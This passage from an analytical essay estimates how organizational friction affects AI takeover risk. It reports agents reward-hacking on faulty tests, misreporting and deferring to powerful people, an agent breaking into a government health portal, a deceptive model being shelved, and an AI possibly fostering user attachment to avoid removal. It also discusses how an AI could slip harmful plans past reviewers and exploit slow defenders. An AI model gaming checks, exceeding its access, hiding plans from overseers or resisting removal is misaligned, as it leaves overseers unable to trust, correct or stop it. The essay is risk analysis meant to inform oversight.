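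Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with MIRI about the trading firms. They accept that if a person has to approve every decision, either that person will start approving decisions without checking them or the firm will lose out to a less careful competitor. But a firm can also limit what its AI can access, watch for unusual behaviour and install automatic stops. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Carelessness can also be bad for business. The self-driving car company Cruise expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind.

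This reply works well for an AI that makes visible mistakes, such as causing a car crash, because customers and regulators can see them. It works less well for an AI that performs excellently until it has something to gain by doing otherwise, since its record would give people good reason to trust it with more. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis because much of it is secret and armed forces face unusual pressures. Forethought worries most about military AI, so the two can both be right. For example, hospitals could take 30 years to hand over important decisions to AI while an army did so in five.

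### Inventing a way around

A superintelligence might also invent something that could do the work of a whole army or industry. It would then need only a few helpers, each doing a small job that looked ordinary, such as filling an order. Because the plan would need so few people, and none of them would know what they were helping with, it would have an excellent chance of working. Its feasibility therefore depends almost entirely on whether such a technology is possible and how long it would take to develop.

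Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, gives a reason to doubt that an AI could do without human organizations. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she argues that people get their power from shared knowledge and cooperation rather than from individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary American of today. Fetching water could take Alice a whole day, while Bob can order drinks from overseas, because he benefits from the discoveries of millions of people and from the banks, shops and communications that let them work together. Similarly, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century.

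Grace concludes that we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than any person to outdo a whole society at technology. The AI would have to draw on society's shared resources like everyone else, and people could decide how much access to give it. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute supports her view of where human power comes from, describing markets and bureaucracies as tools that let people with limited minds solve problems far too big for any one of them.

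But Grace concedes that AIs would probably be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating with one another. Her argument is also strongest against a single AI or a small group. The 300 million AI copies in Holden Karnofsky's scenario would be a society of their own, with more researchers than any country has. They would still lack laboratories, mines and factories, and much of the knowledge needed to run them has never been written down.

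Physical work also limits how much faster thinking can help. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other games, became better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through similar trial and error, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that this took more than two decades, because a failure on a real road can kill someone. Suppose a new technology needs two years of design and then three years of testing and construction. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as people could finish the design in about a week, but testing and construction would still take three years.

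A very capable AI could shorten those three years too. It might choose its experiments better and so need fewer, run many at once, or settle for a cruder design that was easier to build. Nobody knows how much time this would save, and it probably varies by technology. In the meantime the AI would still need the human economy, so it would have to avoid disrupting it badly. Anyone assessing this route should therefore estimate how long the AI would depend on people and how likely they would be to discover its plan in that time.

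### How much work AI had taken over by late 2026

AI had taken over more of the work at the companies that make it than anywhere else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day as before they had coding agents. News coverage of the report put the share of Anthropic's code written by its model, Claude, at 80 percent (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) or more than 90 percent (The Decoder).

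Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that AI had quadrupled their output, and The Decoder reports that the company considers even this slightly high.

METR (2026) published a way to convert the increase in code into an increase in research. Its simplest version needs only the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding, written β:

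research speedup = 8^β.

If coding took half of researchers' time, research would go 8^0.5 = 2.8 times as fast, or 1.7 times as fast if coding took a quarter. These shares are only illustrative. Increasing output on one task eightfold does not make a company eight times as productive, because researchers still have to do the other tasks at their old speed until AI takes those over too.

AI has begun to carry out some research without a human organization. In a demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine copies of Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a shared forum. The Next Web reports that after a total of 800 hours and about $18,000, they had closed 97 percent of the performance gap they were working on. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of it in a week. However, people had chosen the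 problem, and all the experiments took place on computers.

Elsewhere the change is slower. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026, and the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 16 percent of US employees said they used AI at work every day. Counting users can exaggerate how much work AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

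Robots are further behind. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, but most are arms bolted to the floor that repeat a few movements. Market researchers estimate that manufacturers delivered between 13,000 and 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The factories in *AI 2027* make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, roughly 800 times that rate. Cost may not be the main obstacle for long. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. It adds that robots still need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

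These figures fit MIRI's argument in software and Narayanan and Kapoor's in most of the physical economy. Programmers can test code in seconds and undo mistakes, so they lose little by trusting an AI, whereas power station operators cannot experiment so freely. The slower change in the physical economy is only partly reassuring, because AI is replacing employees fastest at AI companies, where they are in the best position to notice that a new model is disloyal. An AI could escape their scrutiny years before it could do without electricians.

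### Whether AIs would make a better organization

An AI that replaced people with copies of itself would still have to run an organization, because the copies would need to divide up the work, pass on instructions and report back. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that if each handover between AI agents lost 3 percent of the original intention, a chain of five would lose about 14 percent. The five human levels in the earlier example lost 41 percent, but the loss at each step is an assumption in both cases. Experiments with groups of agents give a better idea of what goes wrong.

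Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents learn to cheat from one another. His 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running on a single OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. Vaid instructed the agents not to use tricks, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. He counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

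Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read what the others had submitted. In the first round, before there was anything to read, 33 percent cheated. He traced the increase to a line telling teams that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests. In later rounds, 94 percent of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

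Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. They could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. Early warnings from honest agents worked well, but once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. After one round, 11 percent of the agents were cheating, and three rounds later 30 percent were. The rate was 44 percent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent among the rest. If honest agents posted warnings, the overall rate stayed at 12 percent.

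Like the nurses who reported "exempt days", the agents satisfied the check without doing the work. An AI leader could respond by replacing its workers with fresh copies, which no human manager can do. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent otherwise. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent.

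Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. In another study Vaid mentions, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how models rank may depend on the task. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems, and he planted the first cheat himself in most of the experiments. His agents also had no shared ambition. If copies of an AI all wanted that AI to gain power, they would have a reason to do the work properly, although shared goals do not prevent control loss in human hierarchies.

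Cheating is not the only way for a group of agents to fail. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built five simulated offices and ran them 1,158 times with models from seven companies. The agents often did something that was reasonable for their own role and broke a rule of the organization as a whole:

- Several customer service agents could each compensate the same customer, within a shared limit. Together they exceeded it in 47 of 60 runs.
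- A specialist agent gave out restricted information through a go-between in 70 of 90 runs. It had a way to ask what the person requesting it was allowed to see, and never used it for that.
- Agents sent a contract to a reviewer who lacked the relevant policy documents in 149 of 240 runs.
- The final email to a customer misstated whether anyone had approved or requested a discount in 38 of 150 runs, because the meaning had shifted as agents passed the information along.

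The agents also deferred to powerful people. They investigated the cause of a technical fault after somebody had wrongly blamed an outside supplier. They repeated the false claim in 1.7 percent of runs when that person was an intern, but in 20 percent when it was a vice-president with power over them, and in the second case they also looked at less of the evidence. An AI with subordinates like these could end up as badly informed as Vladimir Putin was about Ukraine, even though none of them feared losing a job. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a smaller example, in which an agent could not open a web page and did not report the failure, so the agent in charge kept asking for the same thing.

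Ma and colleagues designed their offices to bring out such failures, so the percentages do not measure how often they happen in real companies. They found that many of the failures were easy to fix. An AI auditor read the records of failed runs, other agents changed the procedures, and the original failures then occurred in only 3 of 100 new runs. But a check for one problem did not prevent others, and the auditor found 30 further faults in the same 100 runs.

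More capable models seem to coordinate better. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 32 puzzles that a single agent could usually solve, then split each puzzle's information between two copies of the same model that had to talk to each other. The weakest models' success rate fell by about half. The loss shrank steadily with capability, and better instructions recovered a substantial part of it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives a reason to expect further improvement. Developers are beginning to train models directly for teamwork, whereas most groups of agents have so far relied on clever prompts.

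So an organization of AIs would have an implementation gap, though probably a shrinking one, and it could repair faults much faster than a ministry or an airline. Human plots fail partly through incompetence and partly because somebody involved objects and tells others. The second kind of failure has protected people best, and an organization of AIs might lack it. The studies above show plenty of incompetence among AI agents but less sign of objection. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's review of real incidents from 2026, describes misbehaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents, with no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop it. Claude Opus 5.5's conduct in Vaid's experiments suggests that developers can train for honesty, but an AI choosing its own staff would have no reason to pick honest agents.

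### Signs that dependence on people is falling

To judge whether AI could manage without people, it is more useful to ask what would happen if the people left or tried to say no than to count the businesses using AI. A firm can use AI every day and still have employees who make the decisions and could do the work themselves.

| Where to look | Sign that dependence is falling |
|---|---|
| AI companies | Models design, test and release their successors, and no employee has both the time and the authority to stop a release |
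| Armed forces | Units can move and fire without anyone present who could refuse, especially if one supplier made them all or one person commands them |
| Companies and public agencies | Staff can no longer do the work when the AI is unavailable |
| Public finances | Taxes on wages make up a shrinking share of revenue, and pay falls well below 60 percent of economic output |
| Factories, mines and power stations | Sites run for months without staff, and robots repair one another |
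| Groups of AI agents | They complete projects lasting months without human correction, and cheating stays rare when nobody checks |

Signs that an AI could do without human organizations will probably appear first at AI companies, because most of the work there happens on computers. They may appear years later in mines and power stations. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will become "agent-only" because agents are faster or cheaper. The first such institutions would be worth studying closely, particularly if they handle money or run physical equipment.

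Strikes are a good test because they show what an organization can do without its people's cooperation. If a dock strike closes an automated port within a day, the port still depends on its workers. If the cranes keep unloading ships for a month without the strikers, an assessor should no longer count the dockers' consent as something an AI would need, and should next ask who maintains the cranes.

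## Counting the delays that hinder the people trying to stop it

A dock strike won't stop an AI that doesn't need dockworkers, but the people who run its servers or license its factories still might. Those people also work in organizations where messages go unread and managers wait for permission to act. Anyone who lowers their estimate of takeover risk because organizations are unreliable should also check how much that unreliability helps the AI by delaying the people trying to stop it.

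### What a response needs

To stop an AI that is gaining power, people have to get through five stages:

1. Somebody notices what the AI is doing. This is usually an employee of its developer or of an organization it has affected.
2. The people in charge believe the warning and see why it matters.
3. Somebody with authority decides to act, often after lawyers, other departments or allied governments have agreed.
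4. That person gives an order to those who control the computers, money or buildings involved.
5. Those people carry it out before the AI can get around them.

If each stage has an 80 percent chance of happening in time, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. The stages go fastest when one organization controls all of them. The UK's AI Security Institute took three days to notice that its test agents were misbehaving, but could then stop them within about an hour because they were running on its own computers.

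### The argument from checkpoints

Some skeptics of AI risk think people would have so many chances to respond that missing a few wouldn't matter. The psychologist Steven Pinker says the way to avoid a malevolent doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips until the whole economy ran without them, and that this was a long way off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI exterminating them and turn the computers off. He has since become more worried, though mainly about people misusing AI.

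Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn these remarks into an argument with three premises:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building the AI, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
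3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions along the way.

The philosophers find this unconvincing for every checkpoint after the AI exists. They define superintelligence to include superhuman planning and persuasion. Such an AI could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities and store backups of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They consider the first checkpoint, deciding whether to build it, more promising. But people would have to recognize the danger before building it, and everyone able to build it would then have to hold back. New abilities have often surprised developers, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risk. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, no leading AI company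 paused.

Their verdict on the later checkpoints depends heavily on that definition. The AIs Holden Karnofsky describes, which are no more capable than people, might well fail at one of those checkpoints. The argument is weaker at the step from its third premise to its conclusion, because people do not always take the opportunities they have.

Additional checkpoints also help less when people are likely to miss them all for the same reason. If people had an independent 30 percent chance of intervening at each of five checkpoints, they would intervene at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. But if they missed the first because they trusted the AI, they would probably miss the rest for the same reason. In the extreme case, if one shared belief determined the outcome at all five, the chance that they would intervene at least once would still be only 30 percent.

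### Whether people would agree to a shutdown

*Takeover Not Required*, a MIRI essay, predicts that people will willingly hand their work to AI and then be unable to agree on taking it back. It imagines researchers finding that they can avert a disaster only by turning off the internet for three days. The machines could be switched off, but no authority exists that the political left and right, or the governments of America, Europe, Russia and China, would all trust. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger to life, and President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute.

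Shutting down AI would do far more harm. The essay compares it to the 2003 blackout, which affected about 50 million people in North America and may have killed as many as 90. According to the essay, the harm would also grow with each generation of AI. If a hospital used to save 100 patients a week and now saves 200 with AI, going back would mean 100 more deaths every week.

The Edison story is weak evidence about emergencies, because a tribute is easy to give up. On 11 September 2001, US aviation officials ordered every civilian aircraft to land, and controllers landed about 4,500 in roughly three hours. The officials had undisputed authority over the airspace, and everyone could see the threat on television. MIRI's essay is more persuasive about a threat that experts still dispute and that several rival governments would have to counter together.

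Joseph Carlsmith is more hopeful about what people would do once the damage was visible. If power-seeking AI has already done great damage, he gives a 40 percent chance that it goes on to disempower nearly everyone, leaving a 60 percent chance that people contain it. He expects weaker systems to fail first, when the stakes are lower. Those failures would give companies and governments evidence and a strong reason to act. But he warns that a repair that works on a weak system may fail on a stronger one.

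Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX quickly once they were convinced it was dangerous, but it took a second crash to convince them. The first, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. The US regulator sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying. After the second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157, China grounded the model the next day, and the United States did so two days after that. Unlike an aircraft, which cannot hide a fault, an AI that survived one failed attempt to gain power might conceal the next one better.

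### Ninety-seven days in Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI's researchers had an internal model look into public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the model tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and took public and non-public files. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) revealed that it also wrote files to the server.

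| Stage | Who had to act | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the breach | OpenAI | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Warn the agency | OpenAI | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Read and confirm the warning | Services Australia | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| Tell ministers and respond in public | Agencies, ministers and the prime minister | 15 to 24 September | 9 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days. It found the breach while reviewing billions of old test and training runs, a review it began only after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. It then held back its warning because it wanted to finish investigating, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

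The warning arrived by email at a public tip address. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. A weekend passed before staff began to test whether the weakness was real. They confirmed it on 15 September and told the national cyber security centre, but the prime minister's office heard nothing until nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing in that first email, yet Bot Mutiny, citing the *Guardian*, reports that Services Australia did not ask the company for details until 22 September.

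Technical staff moved faster than the officials above them because they did not need a minister's permission. They were already repairing the portal on 14 September, before any minister knew about it.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) later examined why the news had travelled so slowly. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method, and finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious hackers. Officials were unsure whether an AI company's agent breaking in by itself was something new, so they did not consider the wider implications early. In terms of the five stages, they believed the portal had a weakness but were slow to see why the incident mattered.

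The delay would probably have been shorter if more had been at stake. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, who called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had seen only aggregated statistics. If hospitals had lost power, ministers would have been on the telephone within the hour. But nobody had an interest in making this warning hard to believe. The agent had also finished long before anyone looked, and a covert AI could use 54 unnoticed days to do much more than read spending figures.

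### What a reporting deadline would change

OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and in October it conceded to Australian lawmakers that it had mishandled the incident, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports. The PM&C review recommends that the government consider a legal deadline for reporting such incidents. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no new duty.

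California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to a November 2026 report in The Paypers.

Suppose that Australia had had such a law, that it had covered the breach, and that OpenAI's time had started on 12 August.

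| Rule | Latest date for the warning | Days from breach to public response, if later steps took as long |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | No deadline (OpenAI wrote on 10 September) | 97 |
| 15 days, as in California | 27 August | 83 |
| 72 hours, as in New York | 15 August | 71 |

Even the stricter rule would have removed only about a quarter of the delay, because a developer cannot report something before noticing it. A deadline that starts at discovery may also discourage companies from looking hard.

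The actual state laws would probably have done less. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. An agent that copied health statistics would be hard to fit into that definition. Developers also send their reports to a California state office, not to an agency in Canberra with a vulnerable server. These laws should help regulators see a pattern across several incidents, but they are too slow to interrupt an attack that lasts an hour.

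### Human oversight that exists on paper

Governments and companies often promise that a person will check what an AI recommends. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect. He argues that the policies can make matters worse, because an agency may adopt a faulty system believing that its staff will catch the mistakes.

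An experiment with radiologists shows how much a wrong recommendation can mislead an expert. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten scans and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 percent.

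In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software had marked them for rejection. Cigna disputed the account. If the figures are right, this is the same kind of decoupling that companies practised with share buybacks, since every rejection carried a doctor's name but doctors had considered hardly any of the cases.

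A tired or trusting reviewer is an obstacle to an AI only if the AI's errors are obvious. An AI that wanted a harmful plan approved could present it in the same form as the good plans it had submitted before. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence that a check has caught mistakes. Airport security agencies test their screeners by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage and counting how many the screeners spot. An AI developer could similarly plant errors in the plans its reviewers check. If the reviewers approved most of those errors, their approval should be treated as very weak evidence that a plan is safe.

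### Who benefits when nobody acts

Organizational friction helps whichever side benefits from inaction. Suppose an AI needs permission from ten officials to run a power station, and each independently agrees with probability 0.9. The AI gets all ten permissions with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. If the AI already runs the power station, and the same ten officials must agree to remove it and are just as likely to do so, the defenders succeed with a probability of only about 35 percent, because a single refusal keeps the AI in place.

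Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked of it. It had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized tasks and at reporting its own actions, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The cancellation is evidence that a developer will sometimes act on its own tests, even when that means giving up a product it had planned to sell within weeks. But this was easier than withdrawing a model from customers, because OpenAI could make the decision alone and no hospital or bank had built anything on the model yet.

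A year earlier, OpenAI had learned how hard that can be. In August 2025 it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. GPT-4o had not plotted to stay, but an AI that wanted to stay could deliberately encourage such attachment, or make itself useful to the people who would have to agree to its removal.

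The same organization can be on either side of this asymmetry at different times. Until March 2019, the 737 MAX could keep flying unless regulators stopped it. After they grounded it, it stayed grounded until they approved its return, which took the US regulator 20 months.

| Situation | What happens if nobody acts | Whom delay helps |
|---|---|---|
| An AI's company applies for a licence | The company cannot operate | Defenders |
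| A developer has not released a model | Customers do not get it | Defenders |
| An AI's permission to operate is about to expire | The AI has to stop | Defenders |
| A ministry already relies on an AI | The AI keeps working | The AI |
| A covert AI is running on rented servers | It keeps running while the bills are paid | The AI |
| A court has frozen an AI company's money | The money stays frozen | Defenders |

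The second row has an exception, because an unreleased model may already be working inside the company. If it writes the company's code or helps train its successor, delay helps the AI inside the company while still protecting everyone outside.

For each step, an assessor should count how many people have to agree before the situation changes, and check whether someone else can replace a person who refuses. An AI can sometimes get around a refusal, for example by having its company try another bank. Sometimes one person can act alone, such as a technician who has the password to switch off a server.

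### Keeping some friction on purpose

People sometimes keep a slow procedure because it gives them time to find out that they were wrong. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US drug regulator, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, although the company repeatedly pressed her to approve the drug. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but only a few in the United States, where it had reached patients through trials and samples.

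Kelsey could hold up the drug without proving that it was dangerous, which is the main appeal of deliberate delay for anyone worried about AI. If a developer has to show that a system is safe before it can run a power grid, confusion and disagreement among experts keep the system out. But waiting helped Kelsey because the harm was appearing in other countries. If an AI behaved well everywhere until it could take control, a regulator who waited would find much less evidence of danger.

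These delays can do a lot of harm. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the stricter drug law passed after thalidomide had cut the number of new medicines in the United States by more than half, and patients went without some that would have helped them. Early in 2020, US rules on approving new tests kept many laboratories from testing for Covid-19 while the virus was spreading unnoticed. Delays that apply to all AI would hinder defenders in the same way. The PM&C review calls for Australian agencies to use more AI in their cyber defences, and every approval a new tool needs gives attackers more time to attack the old defences. A country or company that waits may also fall behind rivals that adopt AI sooner.

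Some of this delay is avoidable if giving an AI more power requires many people to agree and taking power away requires few. In *AI 2027*, six votes out of ten are enough for the committee to keep using Agent-4. If the rule had required seven, the same votes would have ended its use. Permissions that expire after a year have a similar effect, because they lapse if a divided committee can't agree to renew them. They work only if people can manage without the AI when the permission expires, so an organization would have to keep staff who know how to do the job.

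An easy way to stop an AI is also easy to abuse. A competitor could use false alarms to shut down a rival's system, and a hostile AI could do the same to the systems monitoring it. After enough false alarms, the people in charge might start to ignore the real ones. Requiring a second person to confirm each shutdown would prevent some of this, but it would also add a delay in an emergency.

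## Putting organizational friction into a risk estimate

Organizational friction obstructs an AI's plans, but it also slows the people trying to stop those plans. To find out how much friction changes the probability of a takeover, an assessor has to include it in a calculation and see which inputs change the result. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate is a convenient starting point, although it is now more useful as a worked example than as a forecast.

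### Carlsmith's six factors

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming each time that the earlier premises had come true.

| Premise | Probability | How friction could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 0.65 | Very little |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | Down a little, if organizations struggle to make use of them |
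| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 0.40 | Very little |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | Down if the AI's plans fail, up if people ignore warnings |
| The power-seeking grows until it disempowers nearly everyone | 0.40 | Down if the AI's plans fail, up if defenders are slow |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | Not at all |

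Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051,

or about 5 percent. Leaving out the last factor gives 5.4 percent for the takeover itself. The note in which Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 percent gives no new figures for the separate premises.

Carlsmith set the fifth factor, where friction matters most, at 0.40. He reasoned that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, far short of the disempowerment of humanity. But he thought a world where power-seeking AI had done that much damage would already be in serious trouble, and might or might not recover.

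The other five factors multiply to 0.128, so the total is 0.128 times the fifth factor. If friction halves the fifth factor to 0.20, the total falls to 2.6 percent. If defenders are so slow that the fifth factor doubles to 0.80, the total rises to 10 percent.

The uncertainty in Carlsmith's risk estimate is larger than any plausible adjustment for friction. He asked readers not to put much weight on any of his numbers. His low and high estimates for every premise produced totals of about 0.1 percent and about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also called the result a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and said he would add a percentage point or two for that.

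The first two factors are also out of date. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, so an assessor working in late 2026 might set both factors to 1. This alone would raise the total from 5.1 to 9.9 percent. Friction would still change the total by the same proportion, but by nearly twice as many percentage points.

### Splitting the fifth factor by dependence on people

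Takeover scenarios differ in how much they depend on people, and a single fifth factor hides that difference. An assessor can instead estimate separate probabilities of success for AIs that need organizations and AIs that can bypass them, then weight each by the chance that the AI is of that kind.

The following inputs are invented. They show where the answer is sensitive, and no study supports the particular values.

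- With probability 0.5, the AI depends heavily on organizations and succeeds with probability 0.1.
- With probability 0.3, it depends on them partly and succeeds with probability 0.4.
- With probability 0.2, it hardly depends on them and succeeds with probability 0.9.

The fifth factor is then

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.35,

and the total is 0.128 × 0.35, or 4.5 percent.

| Change to the inputs | Fifth factor | Total |
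|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 4.5% |
| A heavily dependent AI succeeds half as often (0.05) | 0.33 | 4.2% |
| A heavily dependent AI never succeeds | 0.30 | 3.9% |
| A heavily dependent AI succeeds twice as often (0.2) | 0.40 | 5.1% |
| The weights become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.59 | 7.6% |

Halving the chance that a heavily dependent AI succeeds lowers the total by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if organizations always defeated such an AI, the total would still be 3.9 percent, because most of the risk comes from AIs that need organizations less. The AI that hardly needs them has a weight of 0.2 but accounts for about half of the fifth factor (0.18 of 0.35).

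Changing the weights has about ten times as much effect. If the chance that the AI hardly depends on organizations rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the chance of heavy dependence falls by the same amount, the total goes up by 3.1 points. So an assessor who already believes that plots through large institutions usually fail gains little from another failed plot. Evidence about robots, automated factories and unsupervised AI companies is more useful because it changes the weights.

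This would not be true for someone who started by thinking institutions were easy to use. If they gave a heavily dependent AI a 0.6 probability of success, their total would be 7.7 percent, and evidence that lowered that probability to 0.1 would reduce the total by 3.2 percentage points. The record of coups, programmes and orders is therefore most useful to an assessor who has never considered it.

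Delays on the defenders' side can cancel the benefit of friction. Suppose friction cuts a heavily dependent AI's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.1, which lowers the total risk from 5.1 to 4.5 percent. If the same unreliable institutions are slow to respond, so that a partly dependent AI succeeds with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4 and a barely dependent one always succeeds, the total returns to 5.1 percent.

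The weights also depend on when the AI acts. An AI that would depend heavily on people today might wait until it could manage without them, if it expected to remain in use and undiscovered. Weights based on the present number of robots would then understate the risk. But waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developer might replace or retrain it first.

### Adding time

Friction that does not stop a plan may still delay it, and a longer plan gives people more time to notice. If the chance of detection is 5 percent each month and the months are independent, the chance of detection within *m* months is

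1 − 0.95*ᵐ*.

A six-month plan is detected with probability 0.26 and a two-year plan with probability 0.71. The 5 percent is another invented figure.

Detection helps only if somebody who can act against the plan learns of it in time. If a response takes three months, people have to detect the plan at least three months before it ends.

| Length of plan | Detected before it ends | Detected at least three months before it ends |
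|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 26% | 14% |
| 12 months | 46% | 37% |
| 24 months | 71% | 66% |
| 48 months | 91% | 90% |

Friction can lower risk by delaying the AI. If it stretches a plan from six months to a year, the chance of a timely warning rises from 14 to 37 percent. A slow response nearly halves the defenders' chance against a six-month plan but hardly affects it against a four-year one.

The people warned must also be able to act. If they stop the AI in half the cases where they are warned, the overall probability of stopping it is 0.33 for a two-year plan and 0.07 for a six-month plan. If the AI already controls the machines it needs, they may learn of the plan early and still be unable to interrupt it.

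A constant 5 percent monthly chance of detection is probably wrong for most plans. The rate should rise when an AI recruits people who know what it wants, and it should be very low for an AI that works in the open and hides only its aims, as in *AI 2027*. At 1 percent a month, a two-year plan has a 21 percent chance of being detected.

Uncertainty about the rate matters too. Suppose an assessor thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 9 percent. The average is still 5 percent, but the chance of detecting a two-year plan is the average of 0.21 and 0.90, or about 0.55, instead of 0.71. A plan that has survived for a year is more likely to be hard to detect, so a quiet year is less reassuring than the simple formula suggests.

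### When a long chain makes the risk look too small

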